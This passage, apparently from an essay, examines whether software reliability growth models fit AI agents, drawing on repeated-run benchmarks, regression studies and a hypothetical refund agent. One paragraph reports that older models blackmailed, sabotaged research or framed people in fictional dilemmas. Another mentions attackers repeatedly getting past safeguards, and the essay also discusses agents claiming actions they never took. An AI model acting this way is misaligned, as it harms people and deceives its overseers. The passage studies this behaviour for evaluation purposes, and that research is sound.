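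However, a constant rate of discovery does not imply a constant failure rate. Some of the failures had gone unnoticed for as long as 60 days, and Wu began spending half an hour a week reading the agent's output, which would uncover old problems. The study leaves out failures that were obvious when they happened and those not yet found. It also does not relate the failures to the number of jobs run. Wu owns and operates the system, and classified the failures with the help of an AI model.

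The study is more useful as a warning about oracles. In one incident, error messages got mixed into the material a language model was supposed to summarise. The model produced a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, the AI company, and the agent sent it to the owner as a routine report. All the automated tests passed. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures. If the refund agent's developers relied on automated checks alone, a growth model might forecast a low failure rate only because such failures never entered the log.

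*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) connects agents to growth models mathematically. It fits a Markov chain to records of an agent's steps. In the chain, the probability of each next step depends only on the current state, and every run ends in success or failure. When failures are rare, the chain leads to the same nonhomogeneous Poisson form as the Goel-Okumoto model. This is a theoretical reason to use Poisson models on agents, but it does not show that repairs would make the failure intensity follow any particular curve. The paper describes the classical models' fit to language-model agents as "indirect".

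In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring agentic systems in three stages: finding structural defects, then detecting errors in individual tasks, then tracking reliability growth. They tested only the first stage. Their agent checked synthetic audit documents in 220 runs, and they knew beforehand that its components were badly connected. One component treated every document as an invoice, which caused 10,057 of the monitors' 10,453 warnings. They had planted errors in 100 of the document sets, but the warnings for these sets looked the same as those for clean ones.

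Boston and colleagues did not repair the agent and test it again, so there was no reliability growth to measure. But their results show how misleading a count of warnings could be. Fixing the invoice defect would remove about 96% of the warnings, and a curve fitted to them would show a large improvement. It would still be unclear how often the agent missed errors in the documents, because the defect had hidden those failures until then.

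Other trends compare different models, so they don't directly show how reliability changes when developers repair the prompts and tools around one model. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents built on newer models did only slightly better on many measures of reliability. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) reports that users filed 68% fewer issues about Llama 3 than about Llama 2, two generations of Meta's open models. Without knowing how much people used each one, we can't tell whether the failure rate fell, or by how much.

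Incident collections have the same problem. *The CASE Framework* (2026) lists 62 documented agent failures: 5 in 2023, 9 in 2024, 37 in 2025, and 11 between January and July 2026. The paper describes the record as accelerating, but the 2026 figure amounts to only about 19 a year, possibly because of late reporting. The counts also do not adjust for the number of agents in use, which changed greatly over these years. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is larger, with 487 records, and carefully defines what counts as one record. Developers can use it to look up similar cases, but Pan and colleagues warn against using it to estimate failure rates.

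### The records that a test needs

A company that runs an agent could carry out the missing test itself. For the refund agent, the log would need to contain:

- the version in use for every task, covering the model, prompt, tools, memory settings and checks, since a change in any of these may alter the failure rate;
- the exposure, recorded as a running count of tasks, with the kind of request and the conditions under which the agent handled it;
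- every known failure, with its position in that count, its severity, when it began, and when and how someone discovered it;
- every repair, with the failure that prompted it, what the developers changed, and the first task that the new version handled.

California's reports don't record how far the fleet had driven when each disengagement occurred, so Zhao and colleagues had to invent those positions. Merkel recommends adding the fleet's cumulative distance to each report. The equivalent record is easier to keep for an agent, because software can number the tasks automatically.

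Failures that nobody notices are harder to record. The developers could draw a random sample of the refund agent's apparently successful tasks every week and have a person compare the conversation, the ledger and the refund policy. The sample size and the reviewers' instructions should stay the same, or a change in how hard people look will appear as a change in the agent. Some tasks should go to two reviewers so the developers can estimate how much the failure rate depends on who is judging.

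With such a log, the developers could fit several growth models to the failures up to a given task, freeze the forecasts, and score them on the tasks that followed. They should include a moving average as a baseline and look separately at forecasts made just before a change of AI model, because a new model may break the trend in a way that fixing a line of code would not. They could use an old log, provided that it included the version numbers.

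## Whether an AI agent has a fixed stock of faults

Developers can examine a growth model's assumptions before they have a failure log to check its forecasts against. Several of the models assume that a program starts with a finite number of separate faults, which programmers can remove one at a time. This describes the refund agent's scaffold reasonably well, but it is much less clear that it describes the language model inside.

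### Faults in the scaffold

Most scaffold faults look like the ones that growth models were designed for. Shah and colleagues classified 385 of them. In one, a program crashed because a method returned nothing where the surrounding code expected a group of values. In another, a wrong setting made the agent run its whole pipeline several times and call its tools repeatedly. In a third, a mistake in the code that ends a run kept the agent from stopping. A programmer can identify, correct and count each of these faults. The sample leaves out problems that developers could not reproduce, but we still have good reason to expect separate faults in ordinary code.

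A scaffold has a finite number of faults at any moment, but that number doesn't stay fixed. A change in outside software can introduce a new fault even when the scaffold's developers haven't changed its code.

Ordinary code can also fail intermittently, for example when two operations sometimes finish in the wrong order, but the fault is still a single mistake in the code. Intermittent failure therefore doesn't by itself show that a language model has no discrete faults.

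### What one fault in a trained model would be

When the refund agent promises money for a bundle item and never pays it, its developers have to decide whether to record the fault as the customer's exact message, the whole class of bundle returns, or the model's tendency to announce actions it has not taken.

Exact messages are the easiest to define and the least useful. Customers can word a request in a practically unlimited number of ways, and a repair for one wording might not help customers who use another. Developers also can't assume that a model treats equivalent wordings alike. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and others in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points. Programmers can make a calculator ignore spaces, so that "17+25" gets the same answer however the user types it,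 but nobody can guarantee that an AI agent will treat two wordings of a refund request the same way.

A class of inputs is closer to the "failure region" of conventional software. Let *K*(*x*) be the share of customers returning a bundle item who send message *x*, and *g*(*x*) the probability that the agent fails on that message. The failure probability for the class is then

*f* = Σ *K*(*x*) × *g*(*x*)

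This is a sensible way to calculate a failure rate, but it doesn't determine how many faults there are. Zhao points out that the right class size depends on the service and on the claim the assessor wants to make. The developers could treat bundle returns as one class, or separate bundles with a free item from bundles bought with a coupon, and each choice would give a different count.

Real agents also have types of task on which they succeed only some of the time. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on routine tasks in business software, with ten versions of each type of task that differed only in the records and values involved. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7% of the versions, but it got all ten right for only 40.6% of the types. The share of types with all ten right would be 78.7% if the agent always succeeded or always failed on each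 type, and about 9% if all versions were equally hard and their outcomes independent.

A tendency can cover many classes at once. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) eight attempts each at 50 simulated banking tasks. In half of the tasks, the agent received a single instruction and no further conversation. On these, the agents reached the right main decision in 574 attempts but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of them, spread over 19 tasks. One could record a single tendency to leave work unfinished, 19 faults, or something in between. A developer would probably most like to change the tendency, but it has no clear boundary, and its failure rate differs from task to task.

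Some of the failures in *Bank-World* recurred much as a coding mistake would. In one task, the agent had to divide $40,000 among three recipients. Gemini got the shares wrong in all eight attempts and Grok in seven, and all fifteen failures produced identical payments, consistent with leaving out a $275 sum that was owed. In another task, all four models deducted processing fees from a merchant's credit and then charged the same fees again, each in five to eight of its eight attempts. A trained model can evidently have something that behaves like a discrete fault, even if nobody can identify the parameters responsible.

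Researchers disagree about how much of the conventional theory carries over. Zhao argues that its concepts still apply to language models and that only the modelling becomes harder. Rabanser and colleagues think that the classical definition of reliability does not yet transfer to agents, partly because it is unclear what counts as a failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that language models lack the explicit specifications that testers use to judge conventional programs. If two teams disagree about what counts as a failure, they are unlikely to agree on a list of faults.

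### Two agents that fail equally often

Growth models require failures to come from causes that developers can find and remove, but they don't strictly require a list of faults. Repeated runs give some evidence about whether an agent's failures have such causes.

Imagine two agents that each fail on 10% of runs. The consistent agent always fails on the same tenth of tasks and never on the others. The erratic agent fails on any task one time in ten. If *f* is the failure probability for a particular task, the chance that *k* repeats of it all succeed is (1 − *f*)^*k*, and for a randomly chosen task we average this over all tasks. With eight repeats, the result for the consistent agent is

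0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

and for the erratic agent it is 0.9^8, or 0.43.

If tasks arrive at random and each one runs only once, no statistical test can tell the two agents' records apart. Because their failure rates are the same, the difference hardly matters for measuring today's rate, but it matters a good deal for forecasting the effect of repairs. Developers can reproduce the consistent agent's failures, look for a common cause and remove it. When the erratic agent fails on a bundle return, they learn little about bundle returns. If bundle returns make up 4% of its tasks and the developers add a check that makes them succeed every time, its failure rate falls only from 10% to 9.6%.

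### What repeated runs show

Rabanser and colleagues ran the largest comparison across model releases. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, agents handle bookings, cancellations and refunds for simulated airline customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

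Rabanser and colleagues measured a task's outcome consistency as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is its success rate over the five runs, and averaged the result over tasks. The measure is 1 when all runs of a task end the same way and close to 0 when they split almost evenly. Consistency was low for all the models, and agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and so varies more.

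The scores are hard to interpret without knowing each agent's accuracy. The consistent agent would score 1, but the erratic agent, whose failures are completely random, would still average about 0.71 over five runs because it usually succeeds. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier draft with 14 models, reported scores from 30% to 75%. They later corrected a mistake in how the draft stated the calculation, so this range may have changed.

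*Bank-World* provides more direct evidence because it reports how many of the eight attempts succeeded for each of the 200 pairings of four models and 50 tasks. Overall, 41% of attempts succeeded. The table compares the results with those expected under two simple assumptions at the same overall success rate.

| Result of eight attempts | Pairings in *Bank-World* | If each pairing always or never succeeded | If every attempt had the same chance |
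| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All succeeded | 23 | 82 | 0 |
| Some succeeded | 126 | 0 | 197 |
| None succeeded | 51 | 118 | 3 |

Neither assumption is close to accurate. The language model that played a bank employee in half of the tasks might have caused some of the variation, but mixed results were almost as common in the tasks without it (61 of 100 pairings, compared with 65).

Other benchmarks show the same mixture in different proportions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. An agent using the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems on an average run. Over five runs, it would solve about 49% every time and 76% at least once, so roughly half of the problems were dependable successes, a quarter were dependable failures, and the rest varied from run to run. Setting the model's temperature,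 which controls deliberate randomness in its output, to zero did not make the runs identical. Small rounding differences caused by the hardware and by how a server groups requests still changed the text, often within the first few percent of a run.

In some cases the model clearly had the ability it failed to use. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) ran 12 models three times on 73 aircraft emergency tasks, and 31% of the model-task pairs gave mixed results. Ten of the 12 models carried out more than half of the required steps they had omitted in another run, whereas a line missing from a program's code would be missing on every run. Results can also vary widely between runs on difficult work. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which sets planning and optimisation problems, an agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs but only 14 every time.

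Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, express the mixture as a single number, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks:

share = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. The consistent agent has a share of 1 and the erratic agent a share of 0. On the hardest GAIA questions, with 64 attempts at each, the share was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for the newer GPT-5. On the easiest questions, GPT-5 reached 0.77. GPT-5's failures were more closely tied to particular questions than GPT-4o's, which should make them easier to diagnose. However, two models are too few to establish a trend.

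The scaffold affects the mixture too. For the refund agent in the first section's table, the share is about 0.5 if tasks of the same kind are equally likely to fail. Nearly all of it comes from stalled payments, which fail every time. Once the developers repair the payment tool, the share falls to about 0.02 and the failure rate halves. The remaining failures look much more like those of the erratic agent. This may well be common, because developers will tend to find and repair reproducible failures first.

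In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied an agent's instructions, time limit and underlying model on four scientific tasks. They ran each set-up five times, and in 42% of set-ups the agent finished some runs but not others. The figure was 18% for astronomy questions and 72% for predicting how RNA molecules fold. The agent's results depended more on what the developers told it about the task than on the size of the model. An estimate of a model's run-to-run variation therefore holds only for the scaffold in which it was measured.

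Over the 24 months of releases that Rabanser and colleagues covered, accuracy rose steadily, but their overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Newer models might still make the problem disappear by failing less. In the blog post, the researchers note that a straight line through the trend would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect that to happen, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. This is their judgement rather than a fitted curve, and they say we'll have to wait and see.

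### Growth without a finite number of faults

A defender of growth models can reasonably reply that randomness between runs is not in itself a problem, because the models use only the failure rate. Suppose bundle returns make up 4% of the refund agent's tasks and it fails on 7.5% of them at random. These failures then occur on 0.3% of all tasks, and the waits between them have the same distribution as if a coding fault caused a failure every time on 0.3% of tasks.

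Not all software reliability growth models need a finite number of faults. In the Musa-Okumoto and power law models, the number is unlimited and most faults have tiny rates. Developers could treat every awkward combination of wording, order history and model tendency as one of these faults without listing them. The Littlewood-Verrall model doesn't count faults. A team that uses any of these three models doesn't have to decide whether a fault is an input, a class or a tendency.

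I find no way around this reply as far as counting is concerned, but it leaves a harder condition in place.

 

Reliability growth models apply only if repairs can reduce the failure rate piece by piece. The erratic agent's 10% failure rate is equivalent to an unlimited number of faults that each contribute practically nothing, so removing a hundred or a thousand of them leaves the rate at 10%. In the power law model, this is the limit *k* = 1, where reliability does not grow.

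Real agents probably combine removable causes with some of this diffuse failure. Suppose that 1 of the refund agent's 5 failures per 1,000 tasks is diffuse. However long the developers test and repair individual causes, the intensity will not fall below 1, whereas the Musa-Okumoto curve in the earlier example forecasts 0.52 at 100,000 tasks. A model with a constant floor could represent this, but the developers would have to estimate the floor from the end of the record, where failures are few. (A new prompt or a retrained model might lower the floor itself, which is a question about repairs.)

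Even without a floor, unlimited faults make progress slow, as the Musa-Okumoto forecasts for the refund agent showed.

### Power laws without repairs

Similar slow declines appear elsewhere in work on language models, but they don't necessarily support the growth models with unequal faults. The closest mathematical match is in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which studies what happens when a model makes many attempts at each problem in a set and needs to solve each one only once.

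If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially. Across a set of problems, however, the unsolved share often falls as a power law in *k*. Schaeffer and colleagues found both patterns in the same data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that attackers tried to get past models' safeguards.

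The explanation is that some problems have very small values of *p*. Suppose that near zero the density of *p* across problems is *Cp*^(*b*−1), for constants *C* and *b*. For large *k*, (1 − *p*)^*k* is close to e^(−*pk*), and the unsolved share is approximately

∫ *Cp*^(*b*−1) e^(−*pk*) d*p* = *C*Γ(*b*)/*k*^*b*

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in *k* requires this kind of density near zero. Results for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, confirmed this. Attackers got past its safeguards on every request within the allowed attempts, so it had no group of very hard requests, and the share of requests it still resisted fell faster than any power law.

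Littlewood's model contains the same integral, with faults in place of problems, failures in place of successful attempts, and exposure in place of the number of attempts. Its gamma distribution of fault rates is proportional to φ^(α−1) near zero. The share of faults that have not yet caused a failure is (β/(β+*t*))^α, which falls as *t*^(−α) for large *t*. The failure intensity falls one power faster, as *t*^(−α−1), because the remaining faults also have lower rates.

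But nobody repairs anything in the experiments on repeated attempts. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries has the same chance of being solved on the ten-thousandth try as on the first. The curve falls only because one success is enough to count a problem as solved. The mathematics describes how long rare events take to appear, whether or not anyone acts on them.

The refund agent's developers could seriously underestimate its failure rate if they overlook this. Suppose that in the earlier example, with 100 equal faults and 5 failures per 1,000 tasks, they list each distinct fault once but repair none. After 20,000 tasks they should expect 63 faults on the list, the same number as if they had repaired each one. New faults would appear less and less often, and a Goel-Okumoto curve fitted to the list would give a failure intensity of 1.84 per 1,000 tasks, although the agent would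 still be failing 5 times per 1,000. To notice the difference, the developers would have to count repeated failures as well as new ones.

In their work on repeated attempts, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how single-attempt success probabilities vary across problems and calculated the exponent from that, instead of fitting a line to the falling curve. On artificial data with a known answer, their method's relative error was about ten times smaller. The refund agent's developers could similarly run a random sample of tasks many times each and estimate the spread of failure probabilities directly, whereas a growth model has to infer it from the timing of failures. They would still have to assume how the probabilities too small to measure are distributed.

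Prediction error also tends to fall roughly as a power law as the amount of training data grows. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the modern study of these "scaling laws" to work by Hestness and others in 2017 and Kaplan and others in 2020. A simple calculation shows why the resemblance to reliability growth might be more than a coincidence. Suppose a model gets a kind of task wrong until it meets one example in training, and gets it right ever after. A kind that makes up a share *q* of the data is still unlearned after *n* examples with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, and it then adds *q* to the error rate. The expected error is

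Σ *q*(1 − *q*)^*n*

which is the expected failure intensity of a program whose faults have rates *q* and disappear at their first failure. In this idealised case, a training example does the work of a repair.

In actual training, a model may need many examples of one kind of task, and later training may undo what it learned. Scaling laws usually describe how well a model predicts text, not whether an agent completes a task. The points on such a curve generally come from separately trained models, and nobody chose the additional data to correct particular failures. The refund agent's developers therefore can't use a scaling law's exponent to forecast the effect of their own repairs.

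## Whether fixing an AI agent removes failures without adding new ones

In the Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models, each repair removes one fault and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. This is close to true when a programmer corrects the payment tool's faulty retry. But the refund agent's developers can also reword its prompt, retrain its model, or switch to a newer model, and each change can affect tasks unrelated to the original failure. Pan and colleagues count retraining and policy revisions as repairs when they apply growth models to AI. This is a sensible way to keep records, but it doesn't mean that these repairs leave other tasks unaffected.

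### How many clean reruns a repair needs

Developers usually check a repair by running the failed task again. The old payment tool failed every time the payment service stalled, so a few clean runs with a simulated stall are good evidence that the fix works. Intermittent failures require many more clean runs. If a task fails on 1% of runs and the repair did nothing, the chance of ten clean reruns is still 0.99^10, or about 0.90. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%, developers need 299 clean runs, the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is less than 0.05.

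The agent fails on 7.5% of bundle returns. If a repair did nothing, the agent would still have a 46% chance of passing ten reruns. It takes 39 runs without a failure to rule out the old failure rate with 95% confidence. If the repair halved the rate, the agent would have only a 23% chance of passing all 39, so this test would usually miss an improvement of that size.

Side effects are harder to detect. A regression is a case that worked before a change and fails after it. Suppose the developers run 500 other tasks once before the repair and once after it, and the agent fails at random on 2% of them each time. About ten tasks will appear to regress and about ten will appear fixed, even if the repair had no effect on them. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) addresses this by running each case several times and dividing the change in its score by the standard error of that change, an index borrowed from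 clinical psychology. A ratio above 1.96 counts as a real change. If a refund task succeeded 9 times out of 10 before the repair and 6 out of 10 after it, the ratio would be about 1.6, so even a drop this large could be due to chance.

Developers can learn more from the same number of runs by grouping related cases. *CASPER* (2026) automates a proposal by Ma and others to look for regressions in groups of similar cases, because single cases are too noisy and an overall average can hide a serious decline in one area. For example, running thirty different bundle returns ten times each would give 300 runs to estimate the failure rate for bundle returns.

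### Code fixes

A code fix removes a known cause of failure, and a programmer can read the changed lines to see what else they might affect and test them separately from the model. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe a tool that records everything unpredictable in an agent's run, such as the model's responses and the results of tool calls. To test a fix, the tool replays some of these from the record and runs the rest with the new code. The refund agent's developers could replay the customer's messages, the model's decision to pay and the ten-second stall, and see whether the new payment tool still pays twice. In their benchmark of six failures, which used simulated model calls, such tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code every time.

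A replay cannot show how the model will respond if the fix changes its input. For example, if the payment tool now returns a message that a payment already exists, the model might tell the customer that the refund was refused. The developers need live runs to check for such errors.

Programmers sometimes break one thing while fixing another, and AI agents that write code do so often. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents a series of requests to change the same program. For every model, the most common type of first failure was breaking existing behaviour, which accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures. In most of these regressions, the agent broke something it had added for an earlier request. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested agents on long-term code maintenance, and most models avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of cases. Only two models, both Claude Opus,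 did so in more than half. If the refund agent's developers have an AI agent write their fixes, they should not assume the repairs are nearly perfect, although ordinary software tests will catch many of the regressions.

### Prompt changes

The developers might add an instruction to the prompt: "Never tell a customer that a refund is on its way until the payment tool has confirmed it." This could prevent the bundle failure and similar ones. But the instruction would be in the prompt for every task, and the model might become less likely to reassure customers whose refunds are merely slow.

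Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, measured how often "skills", written procedures that an agent can load as needed, fix failures and how often they cause new ones. They ran three agents on 486 office tasks, once without skills and once with each of three sets of skills. Across all nine combinations of agent and skill set, agents with skills succeeded 553 times where they had failed without them, and failed 324 times where they had succeeded without them (regressions). They attributed 14 of the 81 regressions on questions about financial documents to skills that the agent never opened. An unopened skill can still affect the agent because its short description stays in the prompt.

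These figures probably overstate the damage, because Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition. If three in ten tasks were as unpredictable as a coin toss, chance alone would produce about 330 apparent regressions and as many apparent gains in 4,374 comparisons. The net gain of 229 is therefore more trustworthy than either total. Tank and Nama treated a task's failure with several sets of skills as evidence of a real effect, but all the sets shared one baseline run, so a lucky success in that run would make several sets look harmful at once.

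Checking changes carefully before accepting them can prevent many regressions. *SAGE* (2026) compared two rules for accepting edits to an agent's skills. Under the simpler rule, accepted edits made an agent using DeepSeek-V4 fail 36.5% of the mathematics problems and 16.6% of the spreadsheet tasks it could already solve. When edits had to pass a statistical test, both figures fell to zero and the agents ended up performing better.

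*EvoMoSkill* (2026) found that narrow edits did little damage once they had passed its checks. None of 27 edits to specialised skills made a reliably solved task fail across repeated trials, although eight led to a failure in at least one trial. With only 27 edits, the true rate of harmful edits could still be about one in ten. The seven edits to a skill shared by all task types did almost as well. Results got worse in two of 42 comparisons by task type, each time by a single task. A developer who keeps edits narrow and tests them repeatedly can evidently come close to the models' assumption that fixes add no new failures, at least on simple simulated tasks.

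The checks can also be wrong. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) audited 150 changes that agents had proposed to their own skills and found 38% harmful, though the sample deliberately included many suspicious ones. In a separate audit, its full checking method missed 11% of harmful changes. The researchers also recorded faulty outputs from 60 skills as correct, then supplied the right fix. The checker undid the fix in 9% of cases because it no longer matched the recorded outputs. A rule for discarding outdated expectations reduced this to 2%.

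### Retraining

Retraining adjusts parameters that the model uses for every task. It can remove a tendency that no single instruction would correct, but nobody can tell from the changed parameters what else the model will do differently. For example, the developers might train the model on thousands of bundle returns in which it issues the refund before announcing it. The model would probably handle bundle returns better, but it might still promise replacement parcels that it never orders.

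Some of Anthropic's older models would blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to reduce this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 through training. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the model's rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

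But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits of other situations. Training instead on examples in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma matched the best test result with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) rather than 85 million, and the resulting model also did better in the audits.

The two repairs looked equally good on the test, so a growth model fitted to the test results would have made the mistake of forecasting much less misconduct after both. Kutasov and colleagues add that training on the test makes remaining problems harder to detect, because the test no longer reveals them. They still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a single known trick for getting past a model's safeguards. Refund failures may be easier to repair than blackmail, but the developers should keep some kinds of task out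 of the retraining data and check whether the repair extends to them.

### Replacing the model

A new model may remove many failures at once, including ones that the developers have never seen. It may also fail on tasks that the old model handled well. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such a case a negative flip, and define the negative flip rate as

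P(new model wrong | old model right)

One study compared successive versions of small open models. Every update raised average accuracy, by between 4 and 29 percentage points. On a set of 500 short programming problems, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions got 17 to 40 of those wrong. The models always chose their most probable output, so random variation between runs doesn't explain these new failures, although some may have been borderline cases where any small change would change the result.

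None of the signals that Sheng and Lu tried predicted well, for all tasks and updates, which cases would flip. On multiple-choice questions, the flips tended to be cases where the old model had been unsure, but on programming problems the old model's confidence did not predict them well. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, but only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

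A new model can also do worse on average if developers keep the old prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked models to grade how well a passage answered a search query, then compared their grades with human ones. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with the human grades on one set of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. With the first prompt, agreement on those queries fell in 5 of the 17 steps from one version to the next. Three repeat runs of the Gemini models gave almost identical averages, so at least for those models the changes were not noise.

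These results also matter if a language model judges whether the refund agent's conversations meet the shop's standards. Before the developers switch to a newer judge, they should have both judges grade the same conversations.

### Why imperfect-repair models don't solve the problem

Statisticians have modeled imperfect repairs since the 1970s. In Goel and Okumoto's imperfect-debugging model, however, a failed repair has no effect, so the model doesn't cover a new prompt or language model that makes an AI agent worse.

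The Littlewood-Verrall model does allow for harmful repairs. In the earlier example, with α = 2, the average rate around the sixtieth failure was 2 per 1,000 tasks. The chance that the next repair gives a rate more than *k* times the average is

(1 + 2*k*)e^(−2*k*)

For *k* = 3 this is 1.7%, and for *k* = 10 it is about one in 23 million. A smaller α would make large increases more likely, but the developers have to estimate α from past repairs. If those repairs were all code fixes and small prompt edits, they have no data on how much harm a new language model could do. The Littlewood-Verrall model also draws a new failure rate after every failure, so a bad repair affects the rate only until the next failure. But an agent given a worse language model would keep failing at the higher rate until someone noticed and replaced that model.

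Growth models are therefore least reliable just after a major change. Suppose the refund agent has completed 20,000 test tasks, and the fitted Goel-Okumoto curve gives 1.84 failures per 1,000. The developers then replace the agent's underlying model, and the true rate triples to 5.5 per 1,000. The forecast stays at about 1.84 because the curve is based only on past failures. On average, the next failure comes after about 180 tasks. A failure that soon is weak evidence of a problem, since the old rate would give a 28% chance of at least one failure within 180 tasks.

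In the first 1,000 tasks with the new model, the developers will typically see five or six failures instead of about two. If they see six and refit the curve to the whole record, the new curve gives a current rate of only 2.4 per 1,000, because the 63 earlier failures outweigh the new ones. Counting only the failures since the change gives 6 per 1,000, which is much closer to the true rate.

In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use this argument against basing safety decisions on the falling disengagement rates of driverless cars. They say that extrapolating from these rates might be justified if developers could show that every update makes the system more reliable, but that nobody has found a way to show this and it may be impossible. Large services show that the concern is realistic. In the last three years of Yim's outage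 records, experiments on the live service contributed to 18.6% of outages and migrations to 9.0%.

If the developers started a new record whenever they replaced the model, they would avoid mixing old and new failures but lose the benefit of all their earlier testing.

### Carrying evidence over from the old version

Regulators already allow some evidence to carry over. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety at least as good as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what such reasoning can justify. Let *p*_A and *p*_B be the failure probabilities of the old and new versions. The assessor states a confidence *c* that the new version is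 no worse:

P(*p*_B ≤ *p*_A) = *c*

Suppose the refund agent's developers are 99% sure that the old version fails on at most 2 tasks in 1,000. Write *q* for this limit, 0.002, and α for the remaining doubt, 0.01. The probability that the old version meets the limit and the new one is no worse is then at least *M* = *c* − α. In the worst case, the rest of the probability belongs to a new version with some higher failure probability *z*. After *n* representative tests without a failure, the expected failure probability of the new version is at most

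[*Mq*(1 − *q*)^*n* + (1 − *M*)*z*(1 − *z*)^*n*] / [*M*(1 − *q*)^*n* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *z*)^*n*]

for whichever *z* makes this largest. A very high *z* does not, because such a bad version would hardly ever pass the tests. The table gives the resulting limits in failures per 1,000 tasks.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | No tests | 100 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
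| 90% | 112 | 2.4 | 2.04 |
| 70% | 311 | 3.4 | 2.14 |

Without any tests, confidence in an improvement provides very little assurance, because in the worst case the new version could still fail on every task. But a hundred tests without a failure bring the limit close to the old version's 2 per 1,000. The 70% row roughly matches Yu and colleagues' results with the first prompt, where agreement rose in 12 of 17 steps. A team that adjusts its prompt for each new model might have good reason to be more confident.

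The limit never falls below 2 per 1,000, no matter how many tests the new version passes, so the argument can show that the new version is about as good as the old one but not that it is better. The limit also applies to an average over the assessor's uncertainty, so the true rate could be higher. Finally, the formula requires the new version to pass every test, and a version that fails on 2 tasks in 1,000 has an 82% chance of passing 100 tests in a row but only a 14% chance of passing 1,000.

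Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is too optimistic to use the developers' beliefs about the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new one, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Tests without a failure are reassuring mainly because they rule out very bad versions. If the improvement has already turned the very bad possibilities into mediocre ones, the tests have less to rule out. In one of their examples, the old version's expected failure rate is 1 per 1,000. After 100,000 tests without a failure, this seemingly cautious method gives the new version an expected rate of about 0.009 per 1,000, while the worst case is 0.026, about three times as high.

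Small doubts about a new version add a lot of testing when the required failure rate is very low. Zhao, Salako and colleagues considered a driverless car whose assessors want 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. If the assessors are already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough. If the company then updates the software and the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessors have no separate reason to believe that the new version is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

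AI companies now often release new models within weeks of each other. That gives the refund agent's developers plenty of time to run a few hundred tests on each version, but no company could drive 170 million miles between updates. If the developers skip the tests and rely on each version being no worse than the last, their doubts add up. With 99% confidence in each step, they can be at least 90% sure after ten updates that the latest version is no worse than the one they tested, but with 90% confidence in each step, the doubts could add up to 100%, which leaves no guarantee.

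## Whether failures in testing represent failures in use

An agent's failure rate can rise even if nobody changes the agent, because the rate also depends on which tasks people give it. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of routine tasks and 4% of hard ones. If hard tasks make up 5% of its use, its overall failure rate is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.00295

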